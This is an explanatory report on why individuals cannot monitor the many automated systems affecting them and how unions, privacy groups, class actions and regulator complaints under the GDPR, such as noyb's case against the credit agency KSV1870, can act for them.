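# Collective oversight of AI systems that individuals cannot track

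## Why one person cannot monitor every AI system

Collective oversight of AI systems means that one body watches, questions and challenges automated systems for many people. Unions, consumer organisations, privacy groups, groups of claimants in court and works councils (committees that employees elect in some workplaces) all do some of this work. A representative is any body that acts for many affected people, whether or not each has asked it to. The alternative is individual monitoring, which relies on each affected person to notice, understand and challenge what a system does to them. Much data-protection law depends on individual monitoring, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

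AI systems range from simple scoring formulas to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools or accounts, without anyone approving each step. Most people run into several a day, usually without remarking on it.

A warehouse worker might deal with five automated systems in one day. A pricing system sets the price of her train ticket, her employer's scheduling software moves two of her shifts, and a lender's scoring model rejects her credit card application within seconds. An airline's AI customer-service agent, which has authority over small claims, refuses her a refund. A buyer's personal AI agent writes to her about a bicycle she is selling, haggles, compares her with other sellers and breaks off contact. She knows which company is responsible for the ticket, the shifts, the card and the refund. But she has no account with whoever runs the buyer's agent, never accepted its terms,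 and may think she was writing to a person.

### Five steps from decision to remedy

She would have to complete five steps to oversee any one of these systems herself. The table lists the steps for the refused credit card, with the GDPR tools meant to help at each.

| Step | What she has to do | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that a system acted | Find out that a scoring model, and not a clerk, turned her down | Notice, and sometimes consent |
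| Getting evidence | Obtain the data and the score that the lender used | Access |
| Judging it | Work out whether the data were right and the refusal fair | Explanation |
| Challenging it | Dispute the refusal with the lender or take it to a regulator | Human review, complaint |
| Obtaining a remedy | Get a correction, a new decision or money | Order by a regulator or court, compensation |

A person who fails at any step gets no remedy, so her overall chance of success is much lower than her chance at each step. With an assumed 70% chance of getting through each of five steps, she would reach a remedy about 17% of the time.

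### Learning that a system acted

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people why it uses their personal data, on what legal ground, and who receives the data. It must also tell them if it makes significant decisions by automated means alone. Organisations usually do this in a privacy notice. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a lender or an employer can often rely on another, such as the need to perform a contract. An employer may therefore not need a warehouse worker's consent before its software changes her shifts.

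People often do not know that AI is involved even in things they choose to use. Gallup (2025) reported that nearly all Americans regularly use AI-enabled products and that almost two-thirds are unaware of it. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) put the share who had used one in the past week at 99%, counting products such as navigation apps. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in February 2026 how often they thought they interacted with AI, 34% chose an answer below "several times a week". The questions differ, but many people must be using AI without thinking of it as AI.

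Decisions that companies make about people are harder to see. Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025 for its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). Of these, 52% believed that financial companies use AI to approve or reject credit and loan applications, but only 16% knew of an automated credit decision in their own dealings. For personalised pricing, in which a company adjusts a price or rate using the customer's data, the figures were 43% and 11%. People most often reported encountering a customer-service chatbot (46%), which is hard to miss. Another 23% had not encountered AI at a financial company as far as they knew, and 16% were unsure.

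Some of the gap between 52% and 16% exists because many respondents will not have applied for credit lately. Consumer Reports thinks AI has probably played a larger part in people's financial dealings than they realise. The survey could not measure how much larger, because it had no lenders' records to compare with the answers. 74% of respondents strongly agreed that companies should disclose AI involvement in the financial services people use.

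Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026. The most common answer, given by 46%, was that they were not sure whether a clinician had used AI in their care. Another 37% said that none had, and 16% said that one had, according to *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, a summary by the trade publication Becker's. Pew Research Center tables from the same survey show that 34% thought they had "not too much" say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 20% thought they had none.

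The Ada Lovelace Institute published a survey of 3,513 UK residents as *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). According to the research institute NatCen, 93% of adults had heard of driverless cars and 90% of police facial recognition, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan eligibility and 18% of AI in welfare assessments. A claimant who does not know such software exists has little reason to ask whether it handled her claim.

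### Getting evidence

If she does know, she can use her right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR. This right belongs to the data subject, the identified or identifiable person whom the data concern. She can ask an organisation whether it uses data about her and demand a copy, along with the purposes and the recipients. The organisation has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complicated.

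*Digital Omnibus reality check*, published in April 2026 by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, examines how companies respond to access requests. noyb reviewed the requests connected with its cases since 2018 and kept at most two per company so that no single firm would distort the results, which left 121. By its assessment, 20 requests (16.5%) received a satisfactory reply, 65 (53.7%) received an incomplete one, and 36 (nearly 30%) received no answer. TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not supplied everything after several follow-up letters, so the people concerned could not check whether the companies had used their data lawfully.

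These were noyb's own cases, not a random sample. The selection probably makes the result look worse than average, because an organisation that brings complaints tends to write to companies it already suspects, and a request that gets a full answer seldom becomes a case. But noyb's complainants also had legal help and the means to keep writing, and noyb expects people without either to do worse. The 16.5% figure is decent evidence that expert help does not reliably get a full answer from companies, including large ones with automated tools for such requests, but it is not an estimate of how often access requests succeed in general.

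Companies can also lawfully refuse some requests. On 19 March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may refuse even a person's first request if the person made it solely to manufacture a compensation claim, as the law firm Gibson Dunn reports in *Europe* (2026). The company must prove this to a high standard. *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data…* (2026), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, cites this as a reason for companies not to start refusing requests that are merely awkward.

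A broader restriction is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would, among other things, let organisations reject access requests that are made for purposes other than data protection or are too broad and unspecific. In *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, René Mahieu objects that a person who does not yet know what a company holds cannot specify what she needs. He adds that nobody can verify a requester's motive, and that the Court has told controllers (the organisations that decide how to use the data) to grant access whatever the reason for the request. The negotiating position that the member states agreed in October 2026 backs changes to simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance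 but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

### Judging, challenging and getting a remedy

A copy of the data does not show how a system used it. The GDPR gives people further rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. They can demand meaningful information about the logic involved, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. But many decisions fall outside these rights. A train ticket that costs three euros more is unlikely to count as a significant effect, and a company can always reply that an employee looked at the case.

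Four drivers challenged the deactivation of their Uber accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. Turki recounts that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the software's decisions. The drivers had to go to court to establish this. Other companies resist at an earlier stage. noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a case in which Swedbank, a Swedish bank, refused to be transparent about its automatic interest calculation.

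Even with a full explanation, the warehouse worker would still have to judge it. When Consumer Reports asked people to imagine that an AI had refused them a loan, 63% wanted a list of all the factors and how much each had mattered. Such a list would let her spot a wrong address or a debt she had paid off. But she could not judge whether the lender was right to give her postcode that much weight, because she has no training in models like the lender's and no information about its other customers.

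If she concludes that something is wrong, she can complain for free to a data protection authority, the public regulator for the use of personal data, but she may wait a long time. In August 2025 noyb (2025) announced that the Austrian authority had ordered YouTube to answer a user's access request, after five and a half years by noyb's count. That order only entitled the user to the evidence. Fines are rare, at 1.3% of cases in an analysis that noyb summarises in its annual report, and they go to the state. For compensation she would normally have to sue and prove her loss. A complaint about the bicycle buyer's agent may not get even that far, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity and there may be no obvious organisation to write to. People lack several other ways to challenge AI agents too.

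### The time it would take

The hours needed can be put into a small formula: the number of systems, times the reviews of each per year, times the minutes per review. As an illustration, assume 200 systems, two reviews a year and 20 minutes for each:

200 × 2 × 20 minutes = 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours a year.

That is more than three 40-hour working weeks. All three inputs are assumptions and could be lower. With 100 systems and ten minutes per review, the total falls to about 33 hours, which is still most of a working week. Twenty minutes is generous for a review that finds nothing, because it is enough to skim a notice and look through the settings, but it is far too little to request data, chase the reply and write a complaint. If one review in ten led to a three-hour dispute, the 400 reviews in the original estimate would produce 40 disputes and add another 120 hours.

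Most people would rightly think that reading privacy notices is not worth their time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this with the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, in which attention is scarce and a sensible person directs it where the expected return is highest. Reading a privacy notice offers little return because the text is long, the harm is uncertain and in the future, and the reader's decision will probably change nothing.

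Suppose that one review in 50 uncovers a €50 loss and one challenge in four succeeds. A customer who spends 20 minutes on each review then recovers an average of 25 cents per review, or 75 cents an hour, not counting the time spent on challenges. If the company has a million customers and one in 50 has lost €50, their losses total €1 million. That is enough to make the search worthwhile for someone, even though it isn't worthwhile for any single customer.

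### Harms that only a comparison reveals

Some harms do not show up in any one person's records, so neither more free time nor an assistant to read every notice would solve the problem.

Suppose a lender rejects 30% of applicants from one part of a city and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. Of every 100 applicants from the second area, the lender rejects 45. It would have rejected 30 of them in either area, and it rejects the other 15 because it treats the two areas differently. All 45 may receive the same letter giving the same reasons, and each reason may be accurate. However closely a rejected applicant studies her letter, she cannot tell whether she is one of the 15.

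Someone who could see many decisions would find the pattern fairly easily. About 160 comparable decisions from each part of the city would be enough, by the usual statistical formula for comparing two proportions (with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The applicant has only the decision on her own application, and her right of access will not get her the others because it covers only data about her.

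A customer who sees a price on her screen cannot tell whether it is higher than what others are charged unless she knows what they see at the same moment. Volunteers working with Consumer Reports found differing prices on the grocery app Instacart by making this comparison. Similarly, a warehouse worker may put two moved shifts down to bad luck until she learns that everyone who recently took sick leave had shifts moved too. People in this position form an inferred group, meaning that an algorithm treats them alike but they do not know that they belong together. They have not met, and nothing on their screens would prompt them to look for one another.

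### The case against privacy self-management, and the reply

Legal scholars have argued for years over a version of this problem called "privacy self-management". The term comes from the American law professor Daniel Solove, who in 2013 criticised the assumption that people can look after their own privacy if the law gives them enough information and choice. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) restates a difficulty central to his argument, that a privacy notice has to be exhaustive to satisfy the law but short and clear to be useful to an ordinary reader. Improving a notice by one standard usually makes it worse by the other.

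People face too many notices to read, according to the summary of Solove in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They also cannot foresee what a company will infer by combining facts that look harmless individually. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) points out that data on a social network often concern several people, so one user's consent exposes others, and that much data collection happens where nobody could feasibly notify everyone affected.

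*Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), an analysis of real privacy incidents, offers some empirical support. It traces the data in each incident and finds no violation at a first transfer to which the person had voluntarily consented. Violations came later, as the data passed from one organisation to the next. If that holds generally, consent boxes appear at the point in the chain where violations are least likely. However, known incidents are a selective sample and cannot include harms that consent prevented.

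The critique is most persuasive about consent. For the other tools, especially access, the best reply is that a right can protect people who never use it, because one stubborn person with a good case can expose a practice that affects millions. Mahieu's examples include Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who went on to found noyb. He pursued Facebook for his data until Austria's Supreme Court rejected the company's claim that he was asking for too much. In another of Mahieu's examples, the campaign group Privacy International used access requests to uncover abuses by data brokers, and regulators then imposed a heavy fine. On this view, the right of access falls short because companies ignore it and authorities let them, and better enforcement could fix both. The critics' remedy also has a drawback. If regulators decided everything centrally, people who want different things would all get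 the same answer. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Informed Consent*, takes a middle position and argues that the law should both protect and empower people.

The reply makes a convincing case for keeping the rights strong, but a much weaker one for individual monitoring. Schrems and Privacy International were not ordinary customers with only 20 minutes to spare, and neither was checking 200 systems. The public also seems reluctant to take on this work. When Consumer Reports asked who should be most responsible for the fair use of AI in finance, allowing up to two answers, 15% named individual consumers and 46% named the financial companies.

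The ride-hailing cases in Amsterdam show what people can achieve with these rights when they organise. Six Uber drivers brought their individual access claims together, asking how the platform matched them with passengers, set their pay and rated them. Drivers for its competitor Ola brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

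## What changes when a representative acts for many people

Together the Amsterdam drivers obtained evidence that each of them would have struggled to get alone. A union, a privacy group or a law firm can do much the same for the people it represents, because all representatives work in broadly the same way. Once they have authority to act, they can compare many people's records, spread the cost of one investigation over everyone who stands to gain, and bargain with a company that would ignore a single customer. They also make decisions that people used to make for themselves, so someone has to be able to control the representatives.

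A representative's authority often comes from a mandate, a person's authorisation to act for her. It can be as narrow as a signature under one access request or as broad as union membership. The representative may also need standing, the legal right to bring the complaint or claim. *AWO Report*, by Jeni Tennison, summarises an analysis of UK law that her campaign group, Connected by Data, commissioned from the law firm AWO. The analysis covered people affected by algorithms that use no data about them. AWO found that limits on who can bring a claim were a significant barrier for these people, as was the lack of transparency about automated systems.

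### Sharing the cost

Suppose a company has overcharged a customer by €30. She has a 50% chance of recovering the money in court, and the case would cost her €500. Her expected recovery is €15, so by suing she would lose €485 on average. Now suppose 100,000 customers in the same position bring one case that costs €1 million. Each pays €10 and still expects to recover €15, a gain of €5 on average. (All these figures are illustrative.)

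The €5 is only an average. The case has one outcome for everyone, so participants either gain €20 each or lose €10 each, and if they lose where the loser pays the winner's legal costs, they would lose more. The average also depends on how many people take part, and with fewer than about 66,700, the €1 million would exceed what the group could expect to recover.

Lawyers call a claim like the €30 one a "negative-value" claim because it costs more to enforce than it is worth. In *Carnegie v. Household International*, the American appeals judge Posner (2004) had to decide whether some 17 million people who had borrowed against their tax refunds could sue together. The courts had rejected an earlier settlement that would have paid each of them no more than $15 or $30. Posner wrote that without a group action nobody would sue individually, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

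The company also has more reason to negotiate with a group. It risks only €30 with the lone customer and can be fairly sure that she won't sue, but it risks €3 million with all 100,000. It may also want a single agreement that ends every dispute. In Posner's case, the lender and the tax preparer had argued for one enormous group while they hoped to settle with it, and objected only after the settlement fell through. Posner held them to their earlier position.

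### Pooling the evidence

A representative also has a better chance of finding out that something is wrong. Suppose that a system treats a share *p* of people differently. The chance that one randomly chosen person is unaffected is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all unaffected is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected person is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

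If the system treats 2% of people differently, a sample of one person has a 2% chance of including one of them. The chance rises to about 50% with 35 people and about 98% with 200.

However, a representative may not recognise an affected person who is in the sample. Suppose the system charges most customers €30 and 2% of them €34. As with the Instacart prices, a customer who pays €34 can't tell that others paid less until she sees their prices. A representative who compares the records of 200 customers would find about four who paid €34, which is enough to raise a suspicion but probably not to work out what they have in common. Finding 50 of them would take about 2,500 records.

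Most of those records have to come from people with nothing to complain about. A helpline that hears only from aggrieved customers could collect 500 cases of the €34 price and still not know what everyone else paid. The formula also requires a random sample, which few representatives have. A union with members in only one warehouse will miss what the same software does in another.

Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, borrows two terms for these difficulties from the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha. A "knowledge gap" exists when people cannot tell that their own problem is part of a wider one, and a "threshold problem" exists when each loss is too small to act on but the total is large. Both arise in one of Tennison's hypothetical cases, in which a train company sets fares by algorithm, using only anonymous statistics on how full its trains are. A software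 fault could raise some fares for reasons unrelated to demand, and a passenger would have trouble noticing. She would also have no right of access, because the company used no data about her.

### Why groups rarely form by themselves

The 100,000 customers usually won't club together, even if all of them can expect to gain. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose someone asks each customer for €10 towards a campaign to make the company lower its prices. One customer's €10 is a hundred-thousandth of the budget and will almost certainly not decide the result. If the campaign succeeds, she pays the lower price whether or not she contributed. She is better off keeping her money, and so is everyone else, so the campaign never starts. This is the free-rider problem, and it arises even when everyone in the group agrees on the aim and how to achieve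 it.

Olson allowed for two main exceptions. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify acting alone, or the members can bargain with one another. A large group needs selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of American farm organisations that deduct their dues from the rebates members receive from farm cooperatives. Unions have sometimes made membership a condition of employment. Groups that are already well placed can arrange such incentives more easily, and Olson noted that doctors and lawyers usually organised before unions emerged. He also wrote that no major country had most of its consumers in an organisation working mainly for consumers. An inferred group is even worse placed than consumers, because its members may not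 know that they belong to it.

Olson's argument is weaker for some of the organisations in this field. He said his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic organisations, and a privacy group that lives on donations closely resembles one. He also expected the person who wants a shared benefit most to bear the burden of securing it while the others benefit without contributing, which fairly describes Max Schrems's long dispute with Facebook. In an appendix added in 1971, he discussed the "entrepreneur", a leader who can sometimes arrange a better deal for a group than its members would reach by themselves. Class-action lawyers are entrepreneurs in a more commercial sense, since they find a claim, build a group around it and take a share of the proceeds.

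### Opt-in, opt-out and acting without a mandate

Under an opt-in design, a representative acts only for people who join. This discourages free riding when money is at stake, because anyone who stays out gets no payment. It helps much less when the aim is to stop a practice, because everyone then benefits. To join, a customer has to hear about the case, realise that it concerns her and sign up, and most people in an inferred group will not realise that it concerns them. If only 10% of the 100,000 customers join and the case still costs €1 million, each must pay €100 for an expected €15. However, the design does give the representative real mandates and a list of people to consult.

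An opt-out design includes everyone who fits the description unless they leave, so inertia works in the group's favour. The US Supreme Court has said that an absent member "may sit back and allow the litigation to run its course" (quoted in *The Negotiation Class*, 2019). The lawyers take their fee from the money they win, so all members share the cost without anyone having to collect contributions. *Litigation Governance* (Coffee, 2010) puts the usual American fee at 15% to 30% of the settlement or judgment. In effect the fee is a tax on the group, and governments use taxes to get round free riding. Because the members never agreed to this arrangement, the Supreme Court requires notice to each of them, a chance to leave, and adequate representation free of conflicts.

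Opt-out can cover people who do not know that they belong to the group, as long as someone with the evidence can describe it. But in a speech that the FTC, the US consumer regulator, published some years ago, the speaker pointed out that members usually still have to come forward and prove they are entitled to payment after the case is won, so opt-out only postpones the effort of opting in. The speaker said that the proportion who did so in some settlements was "astonishingly low". A company that has customers' account details could avoid most of this problem by paying them directly.

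Some bodies can act without any mandate from the people affected. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, an approved organisation can make a "super-complaint" asking the communications regulator Ofcom to look into a problem that affects many users. Those users don't have to join the complaint or even know about it. This approach suits inferred groups best, and it avoids arguments over whether each mandate is genuine, which noyb has faced in its complaints to regulators. Free riding among the people affected no longer stops the case, but someone still has to fund the organisation. A super-complaint leads to an investigation and perhaps an order, but not normally to a payment. People who dislike what the organisation is asking for also can't withdraw from the complaint, because they never joined it.

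### How representatives fail the people they represent

In *Adequately Representing Groups*, Burch asks whether anyone who litigates for others has a legitimate relationship with them and makes adequate decisions. A valid mandate helps establish legitimacy but is little evidence of how well the representative will behave later. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The customer (the principal) relies on a lawyer or organisation (the agent) whose interests differ from hers and whose work she cannot easily check.

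The problem is especially bad in group litigation. According to Klerman's *Posner and Class Actions*, the lawyer effectively chooses the clients, and they have too little at stake to supervise the lawyer. Suppose a lawyer is running the €3 million case for 30% of the winnings and must still pay for €600,000 of work. The company offers €500,000 to settle. If she accepts, she gets €150,000 and each customer gets €3.50. If she continues, with an even chance of winning, each customer would get €10.50 on average, but she would lose €150,000 on average, so she has a financial reason to recommend the offer.

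Klerman describes a worse version, the "reverse auction", in which a company facing rival lawyers settles with whichever one will accept the least. The settlement that Posner's court threw out was for $25 million, or less than $1.50 per borrower if all 17 million claimed. The court suspected that the lawyers and the companies might have colluded. Sometimes the supposed client is part of the arrangement. Coffee recounts that two of America's best-known class-action lawyers went to prison over secret payments to people who served as their plaintiffs.

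Non-profit organisations have other conflicts of interest. *A Participatory Approach to Damages Class Actions* (Litwak, 2026) revisits the legal scholar Derrick Bell's 1976 criticism of American school desegregation cases. Civil rights lawyers pressed for integration, often through busing. Bell argued that many Black parents cared more about improving the schools their children already attended, and that the lawyers often disregarded them. The lawyers believed in their cause and treated the choice of goal as a tactical matter for the movement's leaders. A digital-rights group could easily do the same if it turned down a decent payment for its complainants because it wanted a precedent. Its funders can also influence its decisions, whether they are donors who like famous defendants or investors in a lawsuit who want their money back by a certain date.

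Conflicts among members can also cause trouble. If new scheduling software gives 95% of a warehouse's staff better shifts and gives worse ones to the 5% who care for relatives, a representative who faithfully follows the majority will accept it. In Posner's case, under the rejected settlement's $30 cap, borrowers with more than two loans would have received nothing for the additional ones. The court noticed the conflict but did not think it should prevent group action, because the sums were small and dividing the group would have cost too much. That was probably sensible, but the reasoning that justifies group action for small claims can also justify ignoring differences within the group.

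### Lubin's objection to collective data rights

In *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, Asaf Lubin (2023) takes the worry about minorities further. He criticizes the proposal that groups themselves should hold rights over data, in addition to their members' rights. He calls groups that make unjust collective demands "unjust collectivities", a term from a 1995 article by the political theorist Michael Freeman.

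Lubin points out that a group right needs a line between members and outsiders. Online, such lines are partly arbitrary, and whoever draws them can shut out the people the right was meant to protect. Governments can also use the language of collective rights for their own ends. China has invoked sovereignty, a right of the nation as a whole, while collecting face images, iris scans and DNA from Uyghurs. Lubin adds that collective rights have no settled content, so giving them priority could weaken the minimum protection individuals now have. After Russian forces took the Ukrainian city of Kherson, they rerouted its internet traffic through Russian networks. Lubin asks on what grounds anyone could object to a government that used control over data for authoritarian ends if nations had the final say over data.

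Tennison replies that data and AI systems probably already work best for the majority, and that people call for collective rights so that minorities can defend themselves. She also sees individual and collective rights as complementary, because each covers some harms that the other can't. Lubin would accept much of this, since he calls the collective projects "laudable" and wants them to supplement individual rights.

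His examples of state abuse seem the weakest part of the case. China and Russia did not need collective data rights to do these things, and a consumer group has no comparable power. The examples are more relevant where a government body would speak for the group, as in an Indian expert committee's 2020 proposal to let public bodies serve as "data trustees" for communities. His point about boundaries applies to almost any representative. If a union defines the group as "employees who took sick leave", it may leave out agency workers whose absences the employer never recorded. Tennison's reply does not remove this danger, because a right intended for minorities can still end up under majority control. She accepts this, saying that any framework would need specific rules to make decision-making bodies take minorities into account. Keeping individual rights also helps, because someone the group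 has overlooked can still complain on her own.

### Ways to control a representative

Legal scholars often discuss control in terms of "exit" and "voice", which the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in 1970. A dissatisfied member can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Courts and legal duties offer protection that depends less on the members.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Where it is weak |
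|---|---|---|
| Exit | The dissatisfied member | Claims too small to pursue alone |
| Voting | Enough members to affect the result | Low turnout, outvoted minorities |
| Court approval | A judge | Agreements made outside court |
| Fiduciary duty | Someone able to enforce it | Members who want different things |
| Disclosure | A reader who can use the information | Information that nobody reads |

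Coffee (2000) concluded in *Class Action Accountability* that making exit easier should work better than strengthening members' voice or their lawyers' loyalty. That is plausible for a pension fund with millions at stake, which can hire its own lawyers. For the customer with a €30 claim, leaving the group means going back to an expected loss of €485, so exit helps her only if a rival representative is available. Easier exit could even hurt her, since the large claimants who leave have the most reason to monitor the lawyer.

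Voting suits organisations with a known membership and regular elections, such as unions. Coffee observes in *Litigation Governance* that few people would let a class of small claimants decide by majority vote, because the claimants are hard to identify before the case ends and most would not bother to vote. *The Participatory Class Action* describes a newer kind of American litigation in which hundreds or thousands of people have their own lawyers and can follow the case, so having a say becomes a real check on their representatives. For ordinary class actions, Litwak proposes that courts reward lawyers who involve members and that members be paid for meaningful participation. Such payments are what Olson calls a selective incentive to take part.

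Court approval is the best protection for class members with small claims because they don't have to do anything. Klerman describes the judge as a fiduciary for the class, someone who must put its interests first. Once the two sides have agreed on a deal, neither has a reason to point out its faults, so a cursory review can miss them. In the tax-refund litigation, the first judge approved the $25 million settlement, which failed only because an appeals court sent it back for closer scrutiny. Giacalone (2004) reports in *Posner At His Best Sinking Fleet's Class Action Settlement* that the same appeals court unanimously set aside another settlement, over a mortgage company's distribution of customer information.

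A fiduciary duty can bind the representative directly, as it binds the trustees of a data trust. It is useful against self-dealing, where the breach is clear, but less so in a dispute like the one Bell described, because a lawyer who owes loyalty to parents with opposing wishes cannot satisfy them all. Coffee suggests that Europe should rely less on financial incentives and choose representatives that risk their own reputations. An established consumer organisation might qualify, since it would need the public's trust for its next case.

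Reputation works only if people can find out what the representative did. *The Class Action Megaphone* proposes a legal duty to communicate with class members and a lawyer appointed to keep in touch with them. Most members will probably ignore the messages, for the same reasons they ignore privacy notices. But one journalist, judge or rival organisation that reads them can expose a bad deal on everyone's behalf. Disclosure is particularly important for a body that acts without a mandate, because it may have no members who could leave or vote, and it often doesn't need a judge's approval.

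## Complaints to regulators on behalf of others

Complaining to a regulator is often the cheapest way for an organisation to challenge an automated system on other people's behalf. Filing such a representative complaint with a European data protection authority is free, and the authority can demand company documents that no customer could get. If the complaint fails, the organisation does not normally have to pay the company's legal fees. But the authority decides how quickly the case moves, and it cannot award compensation to the people concerned.

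Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, a data subject can mandate a non-profit body to complain to a regulator on their behalf. The body must have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection. Under Article 80(2), a member state may let such a body complain without a mandate if the body believes a company has infringed people's rights. Few countries took up this option in the GDPR's early years, and complaints without a mandate remained rare.

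Anyone can also tip off an authority, but a formal complaint is more effective because the authority has to deal with it. The authority must report on progress or the outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't or if she disagrees with its decision.

### How noyb chooses a case

noyb is probably the best-known user of Article 80(1). Some of its ideas come from members, the public or whistleblowers, and its lawyers find others themselves. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists what it looks for: a practice that affects many people, a good chance of winning, a large effect for the money, and favourable conditions such as a fast regulator. Some cases are meant to get a ruling from the highest courts on an unclear point. In others the law is clear, and noyb wants an authority to enforce it.

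Because noyb has to be selective, it would probably not be interested in even a strong complaint about a small local firm. In 2025 it had 20 staff and an income of about €1.56 million, roughly three quarters of it from supporting members' fees and single donations.

Once noyb has chosen a practice to challenge, it needs a complainant whose data the company has used. An access request often comes first, and the company's reply or silence becomes evidence. noyb then files the complaint, usually with a national authority that suits the case. If the company's main European office is in another country, that country's authority takes the lead and must show a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute.

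### An energy contract that lasted a minute

noyb's case against the credit agency KSV1870 stayed within Austria, which makes it easier to follow. The country's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), set out the facts in its decision. A man had hired a service company to arrange his electricity and gas contracts. In October 2023 it applied for him to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier. Within one minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating.

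The supplier's software had queried KSV1870 for his "RiskIndicator", a score where lower is better. He said his score was 403. The authority inferred from one of the supplier's letters that the software rejected everyone with a score of 400 or more.

He asked both companies for his data and an explanation. The supplier offered him a less favourable tariff in January 2024, but he had already signed with a competitor, also on worse terms. KSV1870 later rechecked his score by hand and improved it. In August 2024 noyb filed a complaint on his behalf against both companies.

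KSV1870 argued that it only provided information and that the supplier made the decision. The supplier replied that the refusal had not significantly affected the applicant, since he had found another contract. It added that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not check them all by hand.

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person explicitly consents, a law permits the decision, or it is necessary for a contract with the person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the result. The Datenschutzbehörde applied this ruling to KSV1870 and found that it had scored the man unlawfully, because it had no contract with him,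 no consent from him and no suitable law to rely on.

The authority sided with the supplier on one part of the complaint, accepting that the automated refusal was necessary for deciding whether to enter into a contract. It calculated that checking even 6,000 applications a month, at 30 minutes each, would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees, which it thought unreasonable. noyb announced the decision as a win and did not mention that it had lost this part.

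Both companies had failed to tell the man about the automated decision. KSV1870 had explained that the variables in its model could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this explanation trivial because no other effect is conceivable. It gave both companies four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data counted and how they influenced the score. It also banned KSV1870 from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents.

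The decision came on 25 September 2025, 13 months after the complaint. The companies then had four weeks to appeal to Austria's Federal Administrative Court, and a timely appeal would normally suspend the order. noyb expected them to file one.

### Whether the order protects anyone else

The ban covers only one man's data, so KSV1870 could score every other Austrian in the same way without breaching it. The authority's reasoning applies to many more people, because credit agencies seldom have contracts with the people they score. Anyone a supplier turns away because of a KSV1870 score could make the same argument, but they would have to bring their own complaint.

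She would also need good evidence. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, ruled on a case about another credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and in April 2021 he asked the agency for his data. The authority and a lower court both held that the agency owed him an explanation of its scoring. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment because that court had not established that anyone had used the score to make a specific decision about him, and the mere possibility was not enough. The ruling left the dispute open more than five years after his request.

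noyb's complainant could meet this test because he had two emails sent within a minute of each other. A customer who simply never sees the option to pay by invoice has no such trail. To prove that a score was the reason, she may need the very information that she is asking for. This is a serious obstacle for people in an inferred group.

A regulator can investigate more than the complaint it receives. noyb complained in Lithuania about Whitebridge AI, which sells partly AI-written "reputation reports" on people. The Lithuanian authority thought the problem could affect many people and opened its own investigation, which could help everyone in the company's reports. However, the authority stopped examining noyb's complaint, and the complainants can't appeal until the investigation ends.

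Other companies may also take notice. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would influence compliance at their own. But these were only expectations, and the Datenschutzbehörde did not fine KSV1870. There is some evidence that other regulators accept the same legal argument. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Hamburg's authority also applied the SCHUFA principles to the financial sector in 2025. But both authorities were following the Court of Justice, so the Austrian order may have had little influence on Hamburg's decision. noyb is preparing a possible group action against another credit agency, CRIF.

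### The dispute over noyb's mandates

Because Austria has not adopted Article 80(2) of the GDPR, noyb has to find a complainant for every practice it wants to challenge. The Belgian data protection authority thought noyb was wrong to choose a practice first and then look for someone to complain about it.

The case concerned the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. noyb filed the complaint in Austria in August 2021, one of hundreds it had prepared with software that scanned websites for unlawful banners. The Austrian authority passed it to Belgium, where VRT is based. According to the EDPB's Binding Decision 1/2026, the Belgian authority proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of law. The authority relied largely on a March 2025 Brussels court judgment in a very similar noyb case.

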